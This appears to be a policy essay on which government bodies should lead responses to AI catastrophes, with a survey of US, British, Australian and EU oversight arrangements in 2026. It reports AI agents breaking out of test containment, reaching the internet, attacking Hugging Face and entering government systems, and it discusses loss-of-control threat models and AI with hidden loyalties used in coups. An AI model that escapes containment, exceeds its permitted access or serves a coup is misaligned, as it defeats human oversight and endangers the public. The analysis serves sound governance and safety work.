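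An AI developer is best placed to prevent a loss of control over its system that would be extremely costly or impossible to reverse, because its staff built and tested the system and can switch it off while it runs only on the company's machines. Wasil and colleagues expected those staff to see the earliest warning signs. If the system spreads, cloud companies and network operators will have to disconnect machines, probably in several countries. City and state governments will deal with the damage.

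If someone uses AI to attack power and water supplies, the utilities' engineers will probably notice first, and they know which equipment they can disconnect or run by hand. Intelligence agencies are better at working out who is responsible and at disrupting an attacker abroad. The AI model's developer may have records of its use if it ran on the developer's servers, but not if it ran on the attacker's own computer. The local emergency will look much like any long power cut, with hospitals short of generator fuel and people short of water.

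In a biological attack, someone uses AI to help make a dangerous pathogen. Developers can train models to refuse such requests, suppliers of made-to-order DNA can check their customers' purchases, and the police may find the plotters. If all these defenses fail, a doctor or public health laboratory is likely to notice an unusual illness before anyone knows it was deliberate. After that, most of the work is testing, isolating and treating patients and developing vaccines, while the police look for the attacker.

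| Scenario | Task | Information | Legal power | Skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled AI | prevent | developer | regulators, courts | developer, government AI testers |
| | notice | developer, victims | regulators who can demand reports | developer, cybersecurity firms |
| | stop | developer, cloud and network companies | owners of the machines, national governments | the same companies, cyber agencies |
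| | manage consequences | local services, utilities | state and local governments | local services, utilities |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | prevent | utilities, intelligence agencies | utility regulators, police | utilities, cyber agencies |
| | notice | utilities | utility regulators | utilities, cybersecurity firms |
| | stop | utilities, intelligence agencies | utilities, national governments | utilities, cyber agencies, armed forces |
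| | manage consequences | local services, utilities | state and local governments | local services, utilities |
| Biological attack | prevent | developer, DNA suppliers, intelligence agencies | regulators, police | developer, DNA suppliers, police |
| | notice | doctors, laboratories | health authorities | doctors, laboratories |
| | stop | health authorities, police | health authorities, police | health workers, scientists, drug companies |
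| | manage consequences | hospitals, local services | state and local governments | hospitals, local services |

Security bodies matter most in the cyberattack and in finding whoever is behind either kind of attack. Private companies have much of the information and many of the skilled people, which is a problem for the capacity argument. Premise 3 covers only government bodies, but if the supplier of capacity should lead, the company that let an AI system escape would be the obvious one to lead the response.

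Almost nobody would accept that. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) gives part of the reason. A handful of companies have most of the technical expertise in advanced AI, but they lack national security expertise and have little commercial incentive to manage risks to the country. A good leader therefore needs the right incentives and someone to answer to, as well as resources. Once premise 2 includes those conditions, showing that a catastrophe exceeds an authority's capacity is no longer enough to determine who should lead.

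### A security council without a plan

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran on the loss-of-control scenario over two months, starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials and the rest were analysts. They played senior members of the National Security Council meeting to advise the president.

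At the start of the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted the rest of the country. Nobody knew who had done it. A week later in the scenario, participants learned that autonomous AI agents were responsible and had spread through computer systems around the world.

The participants' advice depended on who or what they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They couldn't do both, so they considered it very important to trace the source. This is a strong reason for intelligence agencies to lead on attribution.

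They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Officials can take these steps before deciding whether they face an accident or an enemy.

The participants doubted that the government could do much of what they wanted. They thought it was poor at shutting down selected systems and would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information. They also said it had no detailed plan and that most AI talent was in private companies. The exercises suggest that a security council would spend much of the first day calling companies, but they don't show whether it is the right body to lead, because their designers put one in charge from the beginning.

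Other researchers have found similar gaps. Wasil and colleagues (2024) described an official who receives a worrying report about an AI system and does not know whom to tell, or tells a superior who knows too little to see the danger. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no agreed framework for analysing a loss of control and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets out some basic tests of readiness: whether an emergency plan covers AI, whether agencies have explicit arrangements for coordinating, and whether anyone has held an exercise with an AI scenario since 2024. A country could pass all of these tests under either military or civilian leadership.

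### The cause has an owner

Hurricanes form without any human decision, whereas the most capable AI models come from known companies with known offices. "AI models are not forces of nature," The National Interest (2026) argued in a commentary on the Hugging Face attack. People had turned down the models' safety limits for the test, designed the closed environment, and given the agents a tool through which they could reach the internet. Someone else could have reviewed each of those decisions beforehand.

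Such reviews don't take many people, which weakens premise 1 for prevention. Wasil and colleagues proposed regular government interviews, perhaps monthly, with researchers at the three to five leading developers, inspectors based inside the companies, as at American nuclear plants, and a hotline whose staff could recognise an AI emergency. Few counties could do this, but a large state might, particularly if the developers are based there. It would need a few dozen experts, who are hard to hire, but no helicopters or reserve of troops.

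Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) argues that governments cannot control AI through its developers. It says that any technical lead American companies have is only a few months, that most controls do not apply abroad, and that most do not affect models people run on their own computers. It concludes that all attempts at control are futile, including export controls, kill switches and pauses in research.

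Calling action at the source "futile" goes too far. The July attack started inside a company's own test, where an inspector could have asked why the agents had a route to the internet. Even a few months' delay before a dangerous ability spreads would give utilities time to repair weak points. But the objection is right that the source will not always be within reach. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) reports that agents have also broken out of containment at Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, where no American regulator can send inspectors. For developers abroad, intelligence agencies may be the only bodies that can find out what is going on, which strengthens the case for them to lead on detection.

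### Effects in many places at once

The worst case for mutual aid was when all ten regions needed help at once. Natural hazards other than pandemics rarely cause this, but AI easily could, because thousands of organisations may use the same model or the same vulnerable software. OpenAI's agents got into government systems on three continents, according to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026). Australia began a forensic investigation after an agent accessed non-public files and wrote files to an internal government server.

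This strengthens premise 1 for some resources more than others. A region that lends an ambulance, a generator or a hospital bed can't use it at the same time, but once engineers have written a software repair that works, every region can install a copy. The scarce resource is the team that can write the repair, and one excellent team is worth more than ten mediocre ones. That favours pooling expertise nationally, or even internationally, while each utility installs the repair on its own equipment.

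Access to advanced AI may be scarce too. According to Schneier on Security, Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's most capable models to analyse the attack and plan its defence, because American companies restrict access to them. A national body could agree with the companies in advance which victims should get emergency access. The need to allocate scarce resources was also the best argument for national authority in the Spanish examples, and here too the national body would not need to command the people doing the repairs.

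A biological attack is closer to the disasters governments have faced before. It could fill hospitals everywhere in the same month, as COVID-19 did, and most regions have no factories that can make vaccines. Military logistics would be as useful as they were in Operation Warp Speed, whether or not AI had helped to make the pathogen.

### Events that move faster than a request for help

Bottom-up emergency systems rely on local or regional authorities having time to request help, such as when a Spanish region asks for soldiers. A harmful AI system might do its damage before anyone makes the request.

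*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes automatic circuit-breakers for part of this problem. Stock exchanges already stop trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. An AI circuit-breaker could cut off a group of AI systems interacting too quickly for people to follow. Within a company, it might be an automatic kill switch, and at national level it might be a prepared way of separating networks. If the circuit-breaker itself failed, it would leave the systems disconnected.

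With a circuit-breaker, nobody has to take command during the event. Someone makes the important decision earlier, when choosing the threshold, so whoever sets the rules is the leader. In the United States, civilian regulators oversee trading halts and reactor safety, and civilian regulators could do the same for AI. A military chain of command, often favored for its speed, may still be too slow for an event that lasts a few minutes.

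When an AI system is actively working against human control, Gruetzemacher instead recommends that officials take increasingly severe measures and not relax any of them until they have confirmed that the system is no longer a threat.

- On the lowest rung, they isolate particular systems, and the disruption does not go beyond a single data centre.
- On the middle rung, they shut down clusters of computers or parts of the network.
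- On the top rung, they shut down critical infrastructure such as power, which could cut off medical care, food and water for billions of people.

He thinks preparing this ladder requires authorisation at the national security level. This supports premise 3, but only for one kind of event. The top rung also needs approval from the highest political authority, and an intelligence agency or a general does not have that authority.

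It may also be hard to tell which approach applies. The models that attacked Hugging Face got past barriers their operators had put up, which looks adversarial. But the attack was aimed at doing well in a test, and there is no sign that it was meant to gain freedom or power. An official classifying the attack on the first morning could reasonably have chosen either approach.

Some losses of control would be slow. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology expects that loss of control would most likely emerge gradually, and sets out graded warning levels. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, also treat it as a matter of degree. If they are right, ordinary regulators may have months to act, provided someone tells them. Five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's. A bill described in *AI models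 are escaping their cages*, from Rep. Lieu's office, would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. That deadline is short enough for a slow loss of control, but in a fast one the report would come much too late. Any escalation trigger for AI will therefore need to specify who acts in the first hour, before the official report arrives.

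### Harm that nobody can repair

People rebuild after most floods, but some AI outcomes would be permanent and others would be very hard to undo. Wasil and colleagues note that a developer that has released a model's weights cannot "unrelease" them, because anyone may have kept a copy. They therefore wanted most preparation for weapons-related scenarios to focus on prevention. Gruetzemacher takes the same view of cases where regaining control is impossible, since a response plan would by definition fail.

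A simple calculation shows how this changes the priorities. Let *p* be the chance of an event, *L* the loss it would cause if nobody responded, and *r* the share of that loss that response and recovery can avert. The expected loss is

*p* × *L* × (1 − *r*).

Suppose *r*, the share of the potential loss averted once an event occurs, is 0.8 for a flood. Raising *r* to 0.9 halves the expected loss, as does halving the chance of the flood. For an AI event with *r* at 0.1, raising *r* to 0.2 cuts the expected loss by only a ninth, while halving the chance of the event still halves it. If *r* cannot be raised above zero, only prevention reduces the expected loss.

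The first three premises mostly concern response and who has the most people and equipment for it. If an event is irreparable, nobody has enough of either to matter, so the useful question is who is best at preventing it. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, surveyed 24 American experts on this problem because it is still uncertain which laws and policies work.

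There is a serious case for security bodies here. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues thought that civilian companies could not protect the most dangerous AI systems from foreign spies. They suggested that the Defense Department and intelligence agencies might have to ensure military-grade security for sufficiently dangerous systems. They would respond to a runaway acceleration of AI research by first halting development, securing the weights and calling in experts, all within 48 hours. Later the government would probably nationalise development of such systems. In 2025, however, CNAS wanted a civilian body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to be the lead agency on AI risks.

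These proposals conflict less than they seem to. Guarding a building and its computers is security work, and intelligence agencies know how to protect secrets because their own work includes stealing them. Deciding whether a system is safe enough to train or release is a technical judgement that soldiers have no special training to make. A government could have an intelligence agency test a company's defences while a civilian body decides what the company may build.

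Local preparation is still worthwhile when prevention has priority, because *r* is not fixed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) divides risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. A city can do little about the threat from an AI system on another continent, but it can make sure its water pumps also work by hand. For related reasons, Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) calls for resilience to be a core part of national AI strategy. Gruetzemacher adds that leaders would be more willing to order a necessary shutdown if they knew people could get through it. Local backup supplies may therefore make national decision-makers less afraid to use such options.

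### Why should leadership stop at the national level?

Under the capacity argument, leadership passes from the city to the state, and from the state to the nation, when an event is too large for the level below. Some AI catastrophes would be too large for any nation. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review prepared for the UN's disaster office, reports that researchers often describe a global catastrophe as one that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, now more than 800 million people. If the capacity argument holds, an international body should lead on such an event, a conclusion that most people who want national security bodies in charge would not welcome.

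They could reply that no international body has the troops, laboratories or money to take the lead. This is true, but it changes the argument to one in which leadership goes to whoever already has the resources. For AI, many of those resources are in private companies.

A better argument for national leadership is that national governments answer to voters and can enforce the law, while the United Nations mostly cannot. But American governors and Spanish regional presidents also answer to voters and have their own legal powers. Anyone who defends national leadership on the grounds of accountability therefore has to give some weight to the accountability of state and regional governments.

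One can also accept the objection in part. Participants in all four RAND exercises thought that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital against a rogue AI, and they wanted a private channel to Beijing set up beforehand. Countries could cooperate without a world commander by agreeing in advance on how to warn each other and how to disconnect networks at the same time, while each kept command of its own people. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* offers a sequence of eight criteria for deciding when to involve other countries, and stresses that this must happen early enough for cooperation to help. In 2025, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, called for more consensus on tackling loss of control together.

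So the objection shows that a government need not hand over command when a disaster exceeds its capacity, but a higher level could still coordinate the response. The same distinction applies within a country. If the US and Chinese governments can work together without either commanding the other, the US government and California presumably can too.

An intelligence agency may find the international part of the job especially hard. Its staff routinely assume, often correctly, that China is hiding something. They would have to ask the Chinese government for urgent technical help, possibly before anyone had ruled it out as the attacker.

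### When the security body is the danger

Leading the response to a flood gives an army little lasting power, but leading on AI catastrophes might give it exclusive use of the most capable AI in the country. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines this danger. Davidson discusses the report in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

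People who want to seize a government normally need many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep the state running, and any of these people may refuse or warn somebody. The report argues that if AI systems could do this work, a small group would need far fewer people and would meet far fewer refusals. The report's particular concerns are AI systems built to obey one leader, systems with secret loyalties that inspectors miss, and small groups with sole access to the most powerful capabilities. It recommends strict rules against AI helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and shared access, so that no single group can use the best systems unobserved.

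A security body that led on AI would come close to meeting all these conditions. It would have a reason to obtain the best systems, it could keep them secret, and it would already have weapons or surveillance powers. This doesn't mean its officers would plot against the government. But in the capacity argument, a body's strength is only an advantage, and here it is also a source of risk.

An AI developer could also attempt a coup, a scenario listed by Wasil and colleagues, and the government would need police and intelligence officers to discover and stop it. That is a good reason to give security bodies the power to investigate developers, but a poor one for letting them take over the developers' systems, because the danger would then move to an organisation that already has guns.

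Launching a nuclear missile takes more than one officer, and defenders might also cite this as evidence that armed forces know how to keep one person from controlling dangerous technology. But that safeguard works because each officer is a human being who may refuse, and the Forethought report warns that AI could eliminate such refusals.

In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argued that a human coup attempt would also make it easier for a misaligned AI to take power, because the plotters would have to trust their AI with a great deal and would have few people to watch it. If so, separating control of AI from control of force protects against both dangers. In the Alignment Forum discussion, a commenter imagined leaders using coup prevention as an excuse to put their allies in charge of AI companies, but did not endorse this prediction. The possibility is a reason to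 have the legislature or the courts help choose the supervisors.

Accidents are more likely than coups. A CNAS (2026) study of misaligned AI in national security systems cites two failures of the Patriot air defence system. In 1991 a timing error let through a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, and in 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Such failures led to decades of investment in testing. An advanced AI system would be harder to test, because it might behave differently once in use, and few outsiders would have permission to examine it. If it got out of control, the security body would have to lead the response to its own accident while deciding which facts about it to keep secret. A separate body, with security-cleared inspectors and the power to order a shutdown, would need to be in place before such an accident.

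## National and European bodies now responsible for AI risk

At the end of 2026, no American body has both inspectors and clear legal authority to order such a shutdown. An intelligence agency, several civilian departments and the White House share the work on AI risk, mostly under arrangements that President Trump made in June.

He made them after Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced in April that a new model called Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. Anthropic kept the model from the public because it feared misuse. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks the same day, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for specialists thinking of joining the government.

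### The June order and memorandum

The executive order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives four bodies very different amounts of authority.

| Body | Kind | Task under the order |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | intelligence agency in the Defense Department | its director decides which models are "covered frontier models" |
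| Treasury | civilian department | runs a clearinghouse for software flaws |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | civilian agency in DHS | defends civilian federal systems, and helps agencies, states and local services obtain defensive tools |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | civilian standards institute in the Commerce Department | advises on the testing and on a voluntary framework for developers |

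A covered frontier model is one whose hacking ability passes a certain threshold. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to devise a classified test of that ability. The NSA's director consults other officials and then decides whether a model is covered.

Under the order, the label does not oblige a developer to do anything. The developer may let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before other chosen organisations, called "trusted partners", receive it, and may help officials choose those partners. Under a separate clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The NSA's director leads on classifying models, but the order gives nobody the authority to stop a release.

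The order covers only part of the danger, because a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold. The order does not mention FEMA or assign anyone to manage the consequences if a model caused serious harm. State and local authorities appear in it only as recipients of tools, alongside rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

Three days later Trump signed a companion document for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It is mostly about getting the most advanced AI to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly. It also requires the NSA's AI Security Center to partner with willing companies to protect their technology from theft. The partnerships involve measures such as vetting staff, rehearsing attacks and securing data centres, and they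 leave the companies in control of their models.

Agencies must also make sure that no company can disable an AI system that their missions depend on. This is reasonable for a system that soldiers are using in battle. But if the system escaped human control, the agencies would need to know already how to switch it off without its developer's help.

The memorandum defines "AI incident response", which covers preparing for, detecting and recovering from failures of AI systems. But its public text never uses the term again and does not assign the work to anyone. The classified annex that the memorandum called for may assign it.

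### What agencies have done since June

The Treasury's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, was running by July. When announcing the launch, the White House (2026) said the clearinghouse had begun collecting reports of software flaws and ranking them by urgency, but gave no figures for flaws found or repaired. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that it is housed in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, DHS and CISA.

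The clearinghouse can stop several teams from hunting for the same flaw and tell utilities which patches to install first. But it needs companies to report their weaknesses, and its success will probably depend on whether they trust it enough to do so, according to GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*.

The Treasury is an odd choice to run it. The Treasury knows how to protect banks, but six months before the order it had very little involvement in AI policy. Bessent's personal interest probably explains the choice better than his department's capacity does. Under Premise 2, the job would have gone to the NSA or CISA.

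The voluntary framework is harder to assess because the government has kept it secret. Officials met their 1 August deadline, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 August they briefed a handful of companies and told them the text would stay private. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes industry concern that companies left out of the briefing would not join a scheme they knew so little about.

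The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), it states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, which have no reason to seek the American government's goodwill, so a voluntary scheme could not have done much about them anyway. Still, the omission means that the government's main process for advanced models does not cover the ones that nobody can recall after release.

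In August the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, requested the framework and related records under freedom of information law, and later sued. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the two sides had reached an agreement about the documents in September.

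The government did have to list the records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) found that they included a seven-page framework dated 31 July and 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before its release. The earliest message dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials were deciding who could use unreleased models before they had finished writing the terms.

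It is less clear how much testing the NSA does. Tim Kosiba, its deputy director, said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models" and was talking to the leading developers. He did not say whether any of them had handed over an unreleased model. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operational.

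CISA may have the widest gap between its duties and its resources. By June it had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. The White House had also proposed cutting the agency's budget by another $700 million, according to *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an analysis by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. States and towns will feel this national shortage most, because CISA is the agency the order directs to help them.

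### Who should test the models?

The US government already had a civilian body for testing AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of NIST and began in 2024 as the US AI Safety Institute. It tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding this year at about $15 million.

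In May the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, proposed putting a new evaluation centre in the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. Commerce officials resisted, and people involved told The Washington Post that the dispute had become a "knife fight" (Uren, 2026, *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*).

The intelligence agencies had a good case for a large role. The NSA employs some of the government's best hackers, who can judge whether a model would help someone break into a power station. It can also test a model against real classified networks and keep the results from foreign spies. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" not to give the NSA access to the most capable hacking tools. But Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* also reports that he wanted a role for the Commerce Department.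 He was arguing for access, and an agency can have early access to a model without leading its evaluation.

The first argument for CAISI is that it has a head start in testing and already works with the companies. Uren adds that no single agency has all the expertise the work requires. The NSA's knowledge of computer networks does not help it judge whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. He thinks the government should use the intelligence agencies' skills without giving them the whole task. Horizon reports that OpenAI and others in the industry also wanted a civilian agency to do the evaluations and asked for CAISI to have a more central role. OpenAI has an interest in who tests its products, however, and may prefer a tester it already knows.

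CAISI's position had been weakening for months. In April the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, according to press reports summarized in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026), the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on what leading models could do.

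Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to the instruction. In a letter of 26 June, he praised the NSA's expertise and asked the White House to let the two bodies work together and to have CAISI publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). CAISI had found serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and businesses could use those findings to avoid unsafe products, which a classified test would not have helped them do. Some findings might also help criminals choose a model, but the reported instruction covered CAISI's public reports in general.

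The NSA and the Commerce Department also each have a conflict of interest in testing models. The NSA wants to use the models that its director classifies. Defense One repeats a New York Times report that the NSA was trying out Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The agency might therefore be reluctant to recommend withdrawing a model it found useful. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which gives it a reason to let a product through. Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, whose laboratories have nuclear, chemical and biological expertise and some of the world's most powerful computers.

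Dividing the tests by subject would avoid much of this dispute. NSA staff could lead on hacking, the national laboratories on weapons, and CAISI on how a model behaves when it isn't closely watched. The NSA's AI Security Center reportedly already works with CAISI on evaluations. Officials would still need to settle who combines the results and decides what to do about them, a question they had to answer that same June.

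### Two models withdrawn

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a secret letter ordering it to deny all foreign nationals, including those in the United States, access to two models, Mythos 5 and a version for the public, Fable 5. Anthropic removed both models for everyone, presumably because it could not check each user's nationality. They returned on 1 July.

The Brennan Center says the apparent trigger was another company's tip to officials that foreign adversaries might get round the models' safeguards. The classified test in the June order could not yet have been ready. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the withdrawal, but Transformer found that its work had little influence. By Transformer's account, the decision resulted from a contest among people the president listens to, including Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and the investor David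 Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser.

The legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used a power to notify a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable's users receive answers to their questions and never see the model's weights or code. The department itself has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

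The government's best reply is that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a great many questions and training another model on the answers, a practice called distillation that Anthropic has often warned about. But the essay points out that people can also, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, and the rules do not count giving a foreigner that version as a release. The regulation cited in the letter was also a poor fit, since it deals with military intelligence users from listed countries. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on similar grounds.

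The letter worked quickly. A government that had discovered a real danger in Fable would have wanted this result, and it is hard to see how a state authority could have achieved it worldwide. But a civilian department, not the NSA, issued the order, using a power over trade, and parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 because of it. The episode therefore supports national authority over releases but gives little support to premise 3.

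It was also an easy test, because both models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled.

### Licensing without a licensing law

OpenAI was next, introducing its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said it was limiting the release at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as not wanting such a process to "become the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

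OpenAI's agreement to all this was formally voluntary, but the company had just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that the threat of similar treatment makes the voluntary scheme compulsory in practice. Conner developed the point in October for the legal site Lawfare. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that the public still did not know which models the framework covered or who had a copy of it.

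Conner works for a liberal think tank that opposes Trump on most things, but people with different politics reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the programme a system of involuntary preapproval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Semafor that it could become more arbitrary than anything the Biden administration had done. They seem right about the effect, since the government held back the products of two leading companies within a fortnight and then decided when the public could have them.

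Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, made the opposite criticism, that the order set up much of what a workable system would need but should have made the system mandatory. Both complaints can be true, because a developer with little to fear from the White House could ignore the written rules, while one that depended on its favour might obey requests that no rule supports.

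Developers currently have no published standard to read, whereas a licensing law would at least set out which test they had to pass. The order doesn't specify what would happen if the 30 days ran out before officials had finished testing, or if they and the developer disagreed about a repair, both questions the Brennan Center has raised. Outsiders also have no stated way to find out whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked its maker. Anthropic had been fighting the Defense Department in court since refusing to drop contract limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The administration's allies deny that this dispute had anything to do with the June letter.

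Congress had not given anyone a clear power to stop a dangerous model, and a new law might have taken years. Conner accepts that the executive may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Conner would have Congress grant a temporary power to restrict models. Officials would have to disclose its use, companies could go to court, and Congress might be able to overrule the decision.

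These conditions would matter whichever body held the power. A civilian department, rather than an intelligence agency, sent the letter of 12 June, but the decision was still unaccountable because the department acted in secret, on doubtful legal grounds and without publishing evidence.

### Britain: skill without powers

Britain's AI Security Institute is a civilian body in the government's science department. The government created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. Transformer reports that it has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, which would put the institute's budget close to $90 million a year.

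The institute has close links to the security services. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became the institute's interim director. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. So a civilian institute can draw on intelligence expertise and have access to the prime minister without an intelligence agency running it.

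There is some evidence that the British institute does its job better than CAISI, its American counterpart. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This is only suggestive, because companies choose what to include and CAISI may have reported problems privately. The difference in funding could also explain most of the gap in findings.

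The institute has no regulatory powers, so it can tell a company that its model is unsafe but cannot order the company to fix or withdraw it. It also depends on American developers for early access to their models. In October, Conner asked whether the American framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the institute, which is the tester with the stronger published record, might have to wait until a model is released before testing it.

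### Australia: a general plan for a new kind of crisis

Australia has given responsibility for AI risk to existing bodies. The government's National AI Plan, released in December 2025, leaves regulators in charge of AI harms in their own fields and sets up an AI Safety Institute to advise them. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, names the Department of Home Affairs as "the national security policy lead on AI". This designation covers policy and does not itself give the department command in an emergency. Home Affairs also handles immigration and the protection of critical infrastructure, which makes it about as hard to classify as the American DHS.

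The plan relies on the national crisis management framework to handle a major AI incident. That framework assigns a lead minister to each kind of hazard. The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), a commentary from a defence and security think tank, objects that AI does not match any of the listed hazards. Officials would probably treat an AI crisis as a cyber incident, which would put the cybersecurity minister in charge with Home Affairs coordinating.

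Under the framework, an event is a cyber incident only if it harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems or data. A chatbot teaching someone to make a biological weapon would not qualify, because nobody would have broken into a computer and every system would still be working. Responding under the cyber plan would bring in network specialists when the government needed doctors and the AI developer. The commentary calls for a separate plan that settles in advance who may restrict a model or isolate an affected system. It cites China, which added AI security to its national emergency plan in February 2025, alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks.

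Australia's experience only partly supports relying on general plans, even though no government can write a plan for everything. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) found that the government had added cyber incidents to the framework after earlier crises showed that nobody had clearly defined who was responsible for them. The main national exercises dealt with natural disasters until 2022 and only later included knock-on effects such as long power cuts. By July 2024 almost a third of the published national plans had gone three years without an update.

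The list of hazards grew from 12 to 14 in September 2024, and adding AI would take little effort. The government has promised to consider how the framework should handle AI harms. An exercise that includes AI companies would be more useful than adding AI to the list, because most of them have never dealt with Australia's emergency managers. Many of the models and computers involved would also be abroad.

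### The European Union: powers written into law

The European Union has gone furthest in giving a civilian body legal authority over AI developers. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes the European Commission, through its AI Office, responsible for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

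The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine.

These powers are roughly the ones that American officials improvised in June, but they have a published legal basis and their use can be appealed in court. They are probably slower to use, because the Commission has to follow set procedures before it evaluates or restricts a model. It could hardly have removed Fable in a day. That delay may be acceptable when officials are worried about a model's design, but it may do serious harm when an AI system is already attacking hospitals. The powers are also new, so there is little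 experience of how the AI Office uses them.

The Act has gaps that matter for catastrophic risk. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during such a test, and lawyers could dispute whether the Act applied. The Act also excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states.

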